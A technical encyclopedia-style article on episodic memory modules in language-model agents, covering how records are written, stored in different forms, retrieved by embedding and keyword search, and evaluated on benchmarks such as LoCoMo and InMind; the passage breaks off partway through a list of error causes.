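# Episodic memory in language-model agents: how stored history changes behaviour, and when retrieving it helps or harms

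## What an episodic memory module is

An episodic memory module is the part of a language-model agent that writes, keeps and retrieves records of particular past events, outside the model's weights. It consists of a store of text and a search procedure, and whatever the search returns goes into the model's input. The module lets an assistant use in June something its user mentioned in January, or a coding agent look up how it repaired a similar fault last month. The name comes from psychology, where episodic memory means a person's memory for events they lived through.

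### Models, agents and the context window

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and spaces. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets during training. A language-model agent is a larger program built around such a model, which is called the base model. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), whose framework much later work relies on, describes the agent as a feedback loop. The surrounding program turns observations into text and passes them to the model. It then reads an action from the model's reply, such as a web search or a message to the user, carries it out and feeds the result back in.

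The base model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines this window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. The largest windows Anthropic lists hold one million tokens, which AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, converts to about 555,000 words for recent Claude models.

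A language model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls. A chat looks continuous because the program around the model resends the whole conversation at every turn, which is how Anthropic's API works by default. Once the session ends and the program drops the text, the next call starts without any of that information, because it was only in the input and the model's weights didn't change. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on the same code all week, but has to rediscover the file layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

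The usual argument for keeping an agent's history in a separate store, from which the program picks a few items per request, is that the full history eventually outgrows the context window. Saving every conversation and pasting all of it into each new prompt works at first, but 1,500 words a day fill a 555,000-word window in about a year. An agent whose input includes the output of its tools fills it much sooner.

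### Tulving's distinction

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the term "episodic memory" in a 1972 book chapter. According to Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, he defined it as a system for information about "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. He contrasted it with semantic memory, the organised knowledge a person needs to use language, which he called "a mental thesaurus". Someone who remembers being ill after eating oysters in Brest one August is using episodic memory. Knowing that oysters are shellfish is semantic memory, and most people could not say when they learned it.

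Tulving later made his definition of episodic memory more demanding. In Tulving (2002), *Episodic Memory*, the essential elements were a self, a sense of subjective time, and the special awareness that comes with re-living one's own past. A database has none of these. Engineers have adopted the earlier, simpler idea of a record of what happened and when.

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list five properties that an agent's episodic memory should have. It should last beyond the current input, be open to explicit reasoning, and form after a single exposure. Each memory should also concern one particular occurrence and keep its context, meaning when, where and why it happened. Other kinds of memory have only some of these properties. Semantic memory lasts and is open to explicit reasoning, but it isn't tied to a particular occurrence. Procedural memory, the memory for how to do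 things, also lasts, but it is expressed through performance rather than explicit reasoning. Working memory has every property except lasting beyond the current input.

An agent's context window serves as its working memory. Its procedural memory is partly in its program code and partly in the model's weights, where nobody can read it directly. Its semantic memory may be a reference database or a list of general facts that the agent has inferred.

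Developers can also carry information from old sessions forward by retraining the model's weights on the logs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* calls this a costly form of learning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that new training can also overwrite what the weights held before. An external record stays in its original form until someone edits it, and it can be deleted in a single operation. Pink and colleagues add that the weight-based methods they reviewed do not learn from a single exposure, which is a serious limitation when an event happened only once.

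An episodic memory module works largely like retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and adds them to a prompt, but the two differ in what they store. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that classical retrieval-augmented generation draws on static sources that someone else maintains, whereas an agent's memory builds up from its own interactions. They concede that the boundary has blurred.

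### The read and write loop

Suppose that an assistant has served one user since the start of the year and holds five records about her. The example is invented.

| Record | Date | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Diet | 12 January | The user said she has stopped eating meat and dairy. |
| Commute | 3 March | The user mentioned that she cycles nine kilometres to work. |
| Trip | 20 April | The user is planning a week in Lisbon in mid-June. |
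| Coding | 6 May | The assistant fixed a failing date parser in the user's script by pinning an older library version. The tests passed. |
| Work | 18 May | The user said she is worried that her contract will not be renewed. |

Call the whole store M and a new request q. The module works in three steps:

C = R(q, M, k)

y ~ p_θ(y | q, C)

M′ = U(M, q, y, o)

The retrieval function R compares the request with the store and returns a set C of at most k records, where k is the retrieval depth. The program then places C in the prompt beside the request, and the base model, with weights θ, produces an output y. The sign ~ means that y is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different outputs. The update function U then takes the old store, the exchange and any feedback o (such as the user's reply or a test result) and returns a new store M′. None of these steps changes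 θ, so all the learning happens in M.

On 25 May the user asks what she could cook for a friend that evening. R returns the diet record, which makes the model more likely to suggest a lentil dish and less likely to suggest a chicken dish. Because k is 2 and the system in this example always returns k records, R also returns the next best match, perhaps the trip to Lisbon. That record is a distractor, meaning a retrieved record that does not help with the request. Afterwards U may write a sixth record about the dinner.

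Without access to the store, C is empty and the output depends only on the request q. This is the memory-free baseline. The effect of stored history on a single request is the difference between the distribution of outputs given q and C and the distribution given q alone. This effect can be helpful, harmful, or too small to notice.

Published versions of the loop divide the work slightly differently. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) splits U into writing, which turns a raw observation into a stored item, and management, which merges, summarises or forgets items. Hu and colleagues make a similar split and observe that retrieval need not happen at every step; some systems read from the store only once, at the start of a task. Du stresses that an agent's output affects what goes into the store and the store affects later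 outputs, so one bad record can do damage for a long time. Similarly, Tulving proposed in 1972 that recalling an episode is itself an episode, which memory may then encode.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and keyword search

R must measure how well a record fits a request, most commonly by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a separate model computes from a piece of text. The numbers act as coordinates, and the model is trained to place texts with related meanings close together. The module computes an embedding for each record when it writes the record, and for each request when the request arrives. It then retrieves records by searching for the stored points nearest to the request. With five records a program can check every one, but with millions it uses an index that finds the nearest points approximately and much faster.

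"Near" usually means high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that both embeddings point in the same direction. For example, suppose the embeddings have only three numbers, with the cooking request at (3, 1, 0), the diet record at (2, 1, 0) and the coding record at (0, 1, 3). The request scores 7/√50, or about 0.99, with the diet record and 1/10 with the coding record. The diet record scores much higher even though "cook" and "stopped eating meat" have no word in common. However, similarity of meaning is only a proxy for usefulness. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a log from two sessions ago, which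 may look nothing like the question.

Keyword search is older and matches the words themselves. The standard method, BM25, scores a record higher for each word it shares with the request, and rare words count for more than common ones. It would miss the diet record in the cooking example. But if the user asks which library version the parser needed, BM25 would find the coding record through the words "parser", "library" and "version". The method is still competitive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with a modern embedding model on six sets of questions in *EvoMemBench*, a benchmark for memory methods, using the same base model to answer. BM25 led to more correct answers on all six sets. On one about long chat histories, it reached 50%, compared with 21% for the embedding model. They compared BM25 with only one embedding model in this way, so the result doesn't show which method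 is better in general. Many systems combine the two, and some add the age or importance of a record to its score.

### User history and task history

Four of the five records describe the user, and the coding record describes something the assistant did and how it turned out. User history consists of records of what a particular user said, did or preferred, while task history consists of records of the agent's own earlier tasks, with outcomes where known. Huang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "user-centric" and "agent-centric" memory, and add that a single system may hold both.

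User history and task history can cause different problems. User history describes a person. It can be outdated or irrelevant, or it can bias an answer towards what the person would like to hear. For example, the record about the contract might bias the agent's reply to a neutral question about labour law. Task history contains actions that the agent can repeat. If pinning the old library version was a poor repair that happened to pass the tests, retrieving that record could lead the agent to do the same on the next script.

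Researchers also score the two roles differently. Wang and colleagues count correct answers where memory supplies knowledge, and finished tasks where it guides action. A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the other. A single record can serve both roles. The coding record, for example, also shows that this user writes scripts that handle dates.

### Borderline cases

An engineer needs to know which memory system a record belongs to, because the answer affects how the record should be updated and when it should be deleted. Tulving thought the question uninteresting for human memory, since nearly every task people do draws on several systems.

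Suppose the module had stored only "the user is vegan", with no date. By Tulving's definition, this is closer to semantic memory because it is no longer tied to a particular occasion. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* lists several dimensions on which the two kinds of memory differ, including whether a memory is unique or repeated, tied to a context or free of it, and personal or shared. The undated fact came from one conversation and is personal, but it is free of context, so it falls between the two. It still counts as a record in an episodic module, though a weakened one. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* for naming semantic and episodic memory separately but giving them no different rules for updating and decay. It argues that a general claim should stand until better evidence replaces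 it, while a passing experience should fade unless it becomes part of a pattern. If the user changes her diet, "the user is vegan" becomes false, but "On 12 January the user said she has stopped eating meat and dairy" remains an accurate report of what she said, and the date shows that it may no longer describe her.

A summary of many sessions raises a similar doubt. Du describes an agent whose user corrected a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The agent condenses these events into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which keeps general knowledge about the user but loses the events themselves. A summary that included the dates of the corrections would be more episodic. Loss of detail does not by itself disqualify a summary, since Tulving too came to regard human episodic memory as partly a reconstruction. Both kinds of summary enter the prompt through the same function R and can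 influence the answer in the same way, so it makes sense to study them together and note how much detail each has lost.

A full transcript pasted into the prompt is the hardest case to classify. Zhang and colleagues count it as a form of memory, but Wang and colleagues list models that read the raw text among their memory-free agents. In terms of the loop, the transcript of the current session is context. If a program has saved earlier sessions and loads all of them, there is a store, and retrieval is the trivial case in which C equals M. Such an agent has access to its records, so it is not a memory-free baseline in the sense given above.

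On the questions about long chat histories in *EvoMemBench*, the base model DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 32% correctly with the raw text in its prompt and 52% with Mem0, a system that stores extracted facts and retrieves some of them. Both runs started from the same conversations, so the 20-point gap is between two ways of supplying a history. Labelling the comparison "memory against no memory" would wrongly suggest that it measures the value of having a history at all. The scores alone do not show why Mem0 did better. It may have helped by giving the model less to read, or by keeping material from histories too long for the model's window.

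## What gets stored, and in what form

An episodic memory module can retrieve only what its update function has written. It can store a conversation word for word, or turn it into a list of facts, a summary, a graph or a general lesson. This choice limits which later questions the agent can answer from its history. Every form except the plain transcript also needs extra processing by a language model.

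### One conversation in five forms

Suppose that in the dinner conversation of 25 May, the user asks what she could cook for a friend that evening, and the assistant suggests a lentil salad with walnuts. The user replies that her friend Ana is allergic to walnuts. She adds that she has been eating fish again since the start of May but still eats no meat or dairy. The assistant swaps the walnuts for sunflower seeds and offers baked mackerel as an alternative, and the user chooses the salad.

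| Form | What the store holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Raw turns | All five messages word for word, each with its speaker and time |
| Extracted facts | "Ana is allergic to walnuts." "The user eats fish but no meat or dairy." |
| Session summary | "On 25 May the user planned a dinner for her friend Ana, who is allergic to walnuts. She chose a lentil salad with sunflower seeds." |
| Dated graph | user → is a friend of → Ana; Ana → is allergic to → walnuts; user → eats → fish (from 1 May) |
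| Reflection or rule | "Before suggesting a dish for guests, ask about allergies." |

Raw turns keep the exact wording and need the least processing to store, since the program only saves the text and computes an embedding for each message. But they can be hard for the agent to search and interpret. If the user accepted the salad by writing "Let's do that one", a search for "salad" will probably miss that message, and it means little without the one before it. Words such as "tonight" are similarly hard to interpret a few weeks later.

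Extracted facts are short statements that make sense on their own, so a search can match each one separately. A language model has to read the conversation to write them, and any detail it leaves out is lost. The two facts in the table omit what the user cooked and have no date.

How much information is kept depends heavily on the extraction system. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems on the same paragraph about the footballer Lionel Messi's youth career. Mem0 wrote one long sentence that omitted the opponent in a cup final and the fact that two of Messi's friends moved to England. REMem, the system the paper introduces, wrote 14 facts and ten gists, which are one-sentence event summaries with the dates worked out. From an article on the football manager Ferdinand Daučík, Mem0 extracted a sentence about managing Barcelona and other Spanish clubs but left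 out his name.

A session summary needs only one pass over the conversation, and it preserves connections between events that are lost when facts are stored separately. The summary in the table records why Ana's allergy mattered that evening. But it leaves out the fish, and nobody reading it later could tell that anything is missing. Search is also coarser, because a single embedding has to represent the whole session. *TraceMem* (Shu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by cutting each session wherever the topic changes and summarising the pieces separately. The result depends on the model that does the cutting. GPT-4o-mini divided the same ten conversations into 925 episodes and GPT-4.1-mini into 1,212. When selecting each speaker's personal experiences, GPT-4o-mini then discarded about 25% of its episodes and GPT-4.1-mini about 13%. Upgrading the model will therefore produce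 a different history, even if the rest of the program stays the same.

A dated graph stores people, places and things as points and the relations between them as labelled links. A program can follow the links to find which of the user's friends have allergies, or filter them by date to find what she was eating in April. Plain text search handles both kinds of question badly. However, a graph captures little of a person's reasons, doubts or tone, and its dates can look more exact than they are. In the Messi paragraph, his two friends left for England soon after the end of the season, but REMem stored the date as June 2003. It also stored events from the 2002–03 season under "2002-03", the same format it had used for February 2002 ("2002-02"). A program that filters by date could easily read the season as March 2002.

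The reflection or rule is the only form in the table that could help with a dinner for different guests. It can match a future request that has little in common with the original conversation, but it can't answer a question about what Ana ate. It also doesn't show how little evidence supports it, in this case one salad. Writing it takes at least one model call, and more if the agent first compares several episodes. A wrong rule can cause errors in many later tasks.

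Shu and colleagues counted the tokens REMem used to write memories on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long synthetic conversations with about 600 messages each. Storing raw messages with an embedding model used no language-model tokens, while writing REMem's gists and facts took about 900,000 input tokens and 720,000 output tokens. The gists weren't much shorter than the originals, at about 21,700 tokens per conversation compared with roughly 26,000 for a prompt containing the full text. Prompts became short only because the program retrieved a few records at a time, which worked for raw messages too. Their token counts come to about 600 input tokens per question with raw messages and 900 with REMem's simplest search. On this benchmark, the extra writing is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the answers.

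Many systems store history in more than one form. The transcript is worth keeping if privacy rules allow it, because a developer can rebuild facts, summaries or a graph from it, but can't recover the transcript from any of them.

### How Mem0, MemGPT and Graphiti write

Mem0 extracts and stores facts in two stages. First, a language model reads the latest messages and a summary of the earlier conversation, and lists candidate facts. Next, the program searches the store for the records most similar to each candidate. The model compares the candidate with those records and picks one of four operations: add the candidate as a new record, update an old record, delete an old record, or do nothing.

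After the dinner conversation, "Ana is allergic to walnuts" has no close match in the store, so the model should add it. The statement about fish resembles the January record that the user has stopped eating meat and dairy, so the model would probably update that record. If the user mentions Ana's allergy again in July, the model should do nothing. This keeps the store small and free of duplicates, but the model makes each choice and can discard something useful.

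In the REMem tests, Shu and colleagues found that the open-source version of Mem0 extracted many statements but then left most of them out of storage. Even when they gave it one message at a time so that it would store more, it scored 14.3 out of 100 on REALTALK, a set of real conversations between people, while a model with the full text in its prompt scored 65.1. Shu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, and Mem0 did much better in *EvoMemBench*, where it beat the raw text. Its results seem to depend a good deal on the kind of text and the settings.

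MemGPT treats the context window like a computer's fast memory and an external store like its disk. An operating system moves data between fast memory and disk so that programs can work with more data than fast memory holds. In MemGPT, the base model moves text between the context window and the external store through tool calls. The context window contains fixed instructions, a small editable block of important facts, and a queue of recent messages.

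When the queue approaches its limit, the program warns the base model, which can then copy anything important into the editable block or the external store. The program then replaces the oldest messages in the prompt with a summary and keeps the full messages in external storage. In the example, the model might add "Ana: walnut allergy" to the block in May. If the user asks in July what she cooked for Ana, the model can search the old messages and bring the relevant ones back into the prompt. MemGPT thus keeps the wording that Mem0 discards. But the base model has to manage its memory while doing the user's task, and it may fail to save something or fail to search.

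Graphiti is the graph engine behind Zep, a commercial memory service. It stores each incoming message or document unchanged as an "episode". A language model then identifies the people and things in the episode, matches them to points already in the graph, and writes the relations between them as links. Each link can have four dates: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as out of date.

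Suppose the graph has a link from January showing that the user eats no animal products. The dinner conversation contradicts it. Graphiti keeps the old link but gives it an end date of 1 May, and adds a new link for fish that starts on the same day. It records both changes under 25 May, when the user mentioned them. A program could then work out both what she was eating on 10 May and that the assistant still had the old information that day.

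Graphiti calls the model repeatedly for each episode. Shu and colleagues suggest that this is why it was about a hundred times less efficient at writing to memory than Mem0 or REMem in the REMem tests. To limit the time and expense, they gave Graphiti whole sessions instead of single messages. They also argue that a graph built around people and things breaks up events, because who was there, where it happened and why end up on separate links.

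### Event summaries compared with facts

REMem is a useful test of that argument because it stores both gists and facts, so its developers could remove either one. The base model, GPT-4.1-mini, searched the store in several steps to answer questions, and a judge model marked each answer right or wrong. The judge agreed with human markers on 93 of 100 sampled answers. The table gives the scores on LoCoMo and on Complex-TR, a set of questions about the order and timing of events, such as whom a person worked for between two dates.

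| What REMem kept | LoCoMo | Complex-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Gists and facts | 76.2 | 89.6 |
| Gists only | 74.1 | 87.2 |
| Facts only | 48.9 | 80.9 |

Removing gists hurt REMem more on questions that have answers than the overall drop to 48.9 suggests. Of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, 446 have no answer in the conversation, and the correct response to these is to say that the information isn't available. REMem's score on these rose from 66.8 to 88.1 without gists, probably because it found less and so declined to answer more often. On the remaining questions, its score fell from about 79 to about 38, calculated from the category scores.

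Facts mattered less than gists, but they helped the model combine information from different parts of the history. Removing them lowered the score on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, which require this, from 70.2 to 63.1. Each fact in REMem is only a subject, a relation and an object, with optional dates, so a store that wrote its facts as fuller sentences might have lost less without the gists.

The 27-point drop shows that summaries were essential to a system that had given up the original text, not that they are this valuable in general. A system that searched the raw messages with a good embedding model scored 73.0 on the same benchmark, only about three points below the full version of REMem, so summaries were a modest improvement on keeping the original text.

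TraceMem tests the reverse, starting with event summaries and adding facts. With ten episode summaries in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered 84.3% of LoCoMo's answerable questions correctly. Adding 20 "semantic" records, which are facts extracted from single messages, raised this to 87.0%, and adding 40 instead raised it to 87.9%. The complete system, which also groups each person's experiences into chronological threads and lets the model choose which to read, reached 90.2%.

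The extra facts helped most with multi-hop questions, where adding 40 facts raised accuracy from 82.6% to 89.0%. On questions about time, accuracy rose only from 76.6% to 78.5%, while the complete system reached 86.6%, so putting events in order seems to have helped more there than adding details. However, each of these steps also added text to the prompt. Shu and colleagues did not test adding more episode summaries instead of facts, so the gain may come partly from the amount of evidence rather than its form. They also left out the unanswerable questions, where extra text might have made the model more likely to give an answer.

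### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

The large consumer assistants have considerably changed how they store user history since 2024. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes, called saved memories, that it wrote during conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process called dreaming began drawing on past chats as well in April 2025, and it has been the basis of ChatGPT's memory since June 2026. It combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, it should change a note that the user is going to Singapore in July into one that the user went there in July 2026.

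Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists results from OpenAI's own tests. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to user preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures compare successive versions of a product, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new form of storage.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a personalised answer, such as an old chat or a connected email, though this list may be incomplete. Where the option is available, users can go back to the older list of saved memories, which is easier to check item by item.

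Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction with Claude. The older version of Claude's memory summarised the user's chats every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The current version saves separate topics during the conversation, so a changed deadline is available in the next chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. On paid plans, Claude can also search the transcripts of past chats, so it has access to both extracted notes and raw turns.

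By default, Claude does not save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow it to, and Claude then notifies them each time it saves such information. It never stores certain other information, including government identity numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks. OpenAI describes fewer restrictions on its page and warns that sensitive information may appear in memory if the user shares it.

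Deleting a chat does not delete the memory entries Claude made from it, and does not necessarily delete a separate saved memory in ChatGPT. The user has to delete the memory as well. Otherwise, the store keeps a claim about her without the text needed to check whether it was accurate.

Google's Gemini can use past chats and the user's own instructions. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how users can also type in facts for it to remember. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced an optional feature that also connects Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. This kind of history can include things the user never told the assistant, such as receipts, photographs and videos she has watched. Later in 2026, Android Authority reported that Gemini Live, the voice version, had begun using past chats too. Google is gradually introducing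 a switch that turns all this off for a single chat, although Gemini can still refer to earlier messages in that chat.

### A study of ChatGPT's saved memories

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually stored, using copies of their own records that 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested and donated. They found 2,050 memory entries, which belonged to 65 of the participants.

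Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request, which the researchers identified by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unprompted. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search covered several languages and allowed for misspellings. Both methods would miss requests in unusual words, but these are unlikely to account for more than a small part of the total. OpenAI has written that saved memories relied on "strong cues", giving the example of an instruction to remember something. Judging by these studies, most cues must have been of another kind.

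Dash and colleagues also found psychological information, which includes emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, in 52% of the entries. Desires were by far the most common type, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries. They include ordinary preferences and goals, so the information was often less intrusive than the category's name suggests. Some entries were much more personal. One recorded that a user had felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another described a fear of failure in career decisions.

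About 7% of all entries contained data in the categories that European privacy law protects most strictly, such as health and religion, and 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. GPT-4o assigned these legal categories and matched human annotators only 74% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

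The study's figure of 84% for entries "directly grounded" in what users said is the average share of an entry's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. Such overlap doesn't guarantee that the entry and the history mean the same thing. Against the message that triggered the entry, the overlap was only 47%. The history also included earlier memory entries, so a wrong entry could make a later one look well supported.

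A second check tested accuracy more directly. GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were rated low only because their information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see. In others, ChatGPT had misinterpreted the user. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is plausible but not what the person said, since they could have been looking for a present for a friend.

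Zaman and Hoque found a more serious version of this problem in health conversations, where ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. A question about a week of bad sleep may become a permanent note about a sleep disorder, which the model later reads without a date or any expression of doubt. Both studies used data from before the June 2026 redesign, which OpenAI developed partly to stop notes from going out of date. The new process still writes notes that users didn't request, and it combines more conversations into each one, so users may find it harder to trace a mistaken inference to its source.

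## How a record is chosen for the current request

Most programs pick the stored records whose text is most similar to the request, on the assumption that these will improve the answer. This often works, but a record can be similar, relevant or useful without being the other two.

### Similarity, relevance and usefulness

A record is similar to a request if the two texts resemble each other, in their words or in their embeddings. It is relevant if it contains information that bears on the request, and useful if the base model answers better with it than without it. Where s(y) is the quality of an answer y, the usefulness of a record m for a request q is

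u(m, q) = E[s(y) | q, {m}] − E[s(y) | q, ∅]

Here E is the average over the answers the model might give, and ∅ means the prompt contains no records. The result is negative if the record makes the answer worse. It depends on the model, since a weak model may fail to apply a record that a stronger one would use.

A similar record can be irrelevant. Suppose the user writes that her friend Ana is about to start cycling nine kilometres to work and needs a bicycle. The commute record matches this message almost word for word, but it is about the wrong person.

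A relevant record can be useless if the request already contains the same information. For example, if the user asks for a lentil recipe without meat or dairy, the diet record is relevant, but the answer would probably be the same without it.

A similar record can also mislead the agent. Suppose another script fails with the same error message as the date parser, but because of a time-zone mistake. The coding record closely matches the new request, so the agent may pin the old library version again and leave the time-zone mistake unfixed.

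The opposite case, in which the essential record doesn't resemble the request, is the hardest for a search program. *Keep It InMind* (2026) introduced InMind, a benchmark of 125 such cases. In one, a user with a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. The request doesn't mention nuts, the allergy record doesn't mention baking, and neither mentions that macarons contain almond flour. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a user with high blood pressure asks about cold medicine. Some common decongestants would be unsafe for this user. Among 241 stored exchanges, embedding search ranked the one about blood pressure 54th and BM25 ranked it 178th.

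BM25 ranked the essential exchange first in 1.6% of the 125 tasks, and embedding search never did. When given the fact directly, GPT-5-mini applied it correctly in 84% of tasks, so the main obstacle was retrieval. The benchmark is built from facts that have no obvious connection to the request, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

### The Generative Agents score

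Many programs add other signals to similarity. The best-known formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated town whose characters are controlled by a language model:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the program last retrieved the record, so it halves about every six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each record when the program writes it, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. "Relevance" in this formula is cosine similarity, so it measures resemblance rather than relevance in the sense above. The program rescales each signal so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights α are 1.

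The tables below apply the formula to the five records of the running example on 25 May, before the program has retrieved any of them. The two requests are the dinner question and "Another script is failing on dates. How did we fix the last one?" The similarities and importance ratings are invented. The ratings are 8 for work, 5 each for diet and trip, and 2 each for commute and coding. All values in the first table have been rescaled.

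| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance to dinner | Relevance to script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Commute | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Trip | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Coding | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

| Record | Dinner, all weights 1 | Dinner, relevance weight 3 | Script, all weights 1 | Script, relevance weight 3 |
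|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 1.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commute | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Trip | 0.93 | 1.73 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| Coding | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 3.24 |
| Work | 2.10 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 2.60 |

With equal weights, the record of the user's worry about her contract ranks first for both requests because it is the newest and has the highest importance rating. Raising the relevance weight to 3 puts the diet record first for the dinner request and the coding record first for the script request.

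Counting recency from the last retrieval can also rank records retrieved for an earlier question above the one the user needs now. With equal weights and k = 2, the dinner question retrieves the work and diet records, which makes both recent. If the user asks about the script an hour later, the diet record scores 1.50 and the coding record only 1.10. The program then returns the work and diet records again and leaves out the coding record, which describes the repair she asked about.

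The simulated town was less exposed to these errors because its records were hours or days old rather than months, and the program filled the context window instead of stopping at two records. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme. An assistant that serves someone for months needs at least a slower decay and a higher weight on relevance.

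### Combined search and reranking

Keyword search and embedding search miss different records, so a program can run both, merge the two lists and have another model reorder the candidates, which is called reranking. The reranker is often a cross-encoder, a fairly small model that reads the request and one record together and returns a score. This score can reflect details that cosine similarity misses, because the module computes a record's embedding before the request arrives. But the cross-encoder has to run once for every candidate, so programs usually give it only a shortlist.

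In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind without the keyword search. It splits the raw conversation into passages of 256 tokens, finds the 128 nearest by cosine similarity and uses a cross-encoder to select 15 of them. It scored highest among the memory systems they compared in six of seven settings, though sometimes by less than a point. On MemoryAgentBench, which tests memory on several kinds of task, removing the cross-encoder lowered the score from 48.3 to 44.4.

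Reranking can't recover a record that is missing from the shortlist. If the program takes ten candidates from each search, the exchange about blood pressure never reaches the reranker. Jetriever, which Li and colleagues built, therefore has no shortlist. A model called Jev estimates the probability that each stored exchange contains information needed for a good personal answer, including indirectly relevant information. On InMind, this ranked the essential exchange first in 84.8% of tasks. With the top five exchanges in its prompt, GPT-5-mini applied the fact correctly in 76% of tasks, compared with at most 16% for the other systems.

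The choice of scoring model strongly affects whether the essential exchange is ranked first. On 20 of the tasks, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B placed that exchange among its top 50 in 18 cases but first in only eight, while Jev placed it first in 17. Qwen usually detected the connection, but it also gave high scores to many loosely related exchanges. InMind is earlier work by the group behind Jetriever, and its emphasis on indirect connections suits their method. Jetriever's advantage was smaller on 60 questions from MemoryAgentBench, where it did better than a rival system on 13, worse on three and equally well on 44. Jetriever cost about 0.8 US cents per request with a store of 241 exchanges, and the cost rises as the store grows.

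### Three ways of writing and three ways of retrieving

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) compared how much the form of the records and the search method affect answer accuracy. They stored the LoCoMo conversations as raw chunks of three messages, as extracted facts in the style of Mem0, and as session summaries in the style of MemGPT. They searched each store with BM25, with embeddings, and with both combined, using GPT-5.2 to rerank the merged candidates. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions, using five retrieved records for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

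| Form of the records | BM25 | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 59.2 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 49.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 62.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Average | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.2 |

Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across the retrieval methods, a difference of 20 points. Yuan and colleagues report a difference of only 3 to 8 points across write strategies and conclude that retrieval matters more. In their results, the difference across write strategies is somewhat larger, at about 8 points with embedding or combined search and 13 with BM25. Averaged over the three search methods, the write strategies differ by 6.4 points.

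Most of the 20-point span comes from the poor results of BM25, although BM25 did better than embeddings in *EvoMemBench*. Moving from embeddings to the combined search added only 3 to 5 points, less than the difference between raw chunks and summaries. A developer who already has a good embedding search may therefore gain as much from keeping the raw text as from adding a reranker. The comparison between write strategies isn't entirely fair, because five facts, five chunks and five summaries contain very different amounts of text.

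The study also sorted the wrong answers by cause:

- **Retrieval failures**, in which the prompt lacked the necessary information, affected between 11% and 46% of all questions, depending on the configuration.
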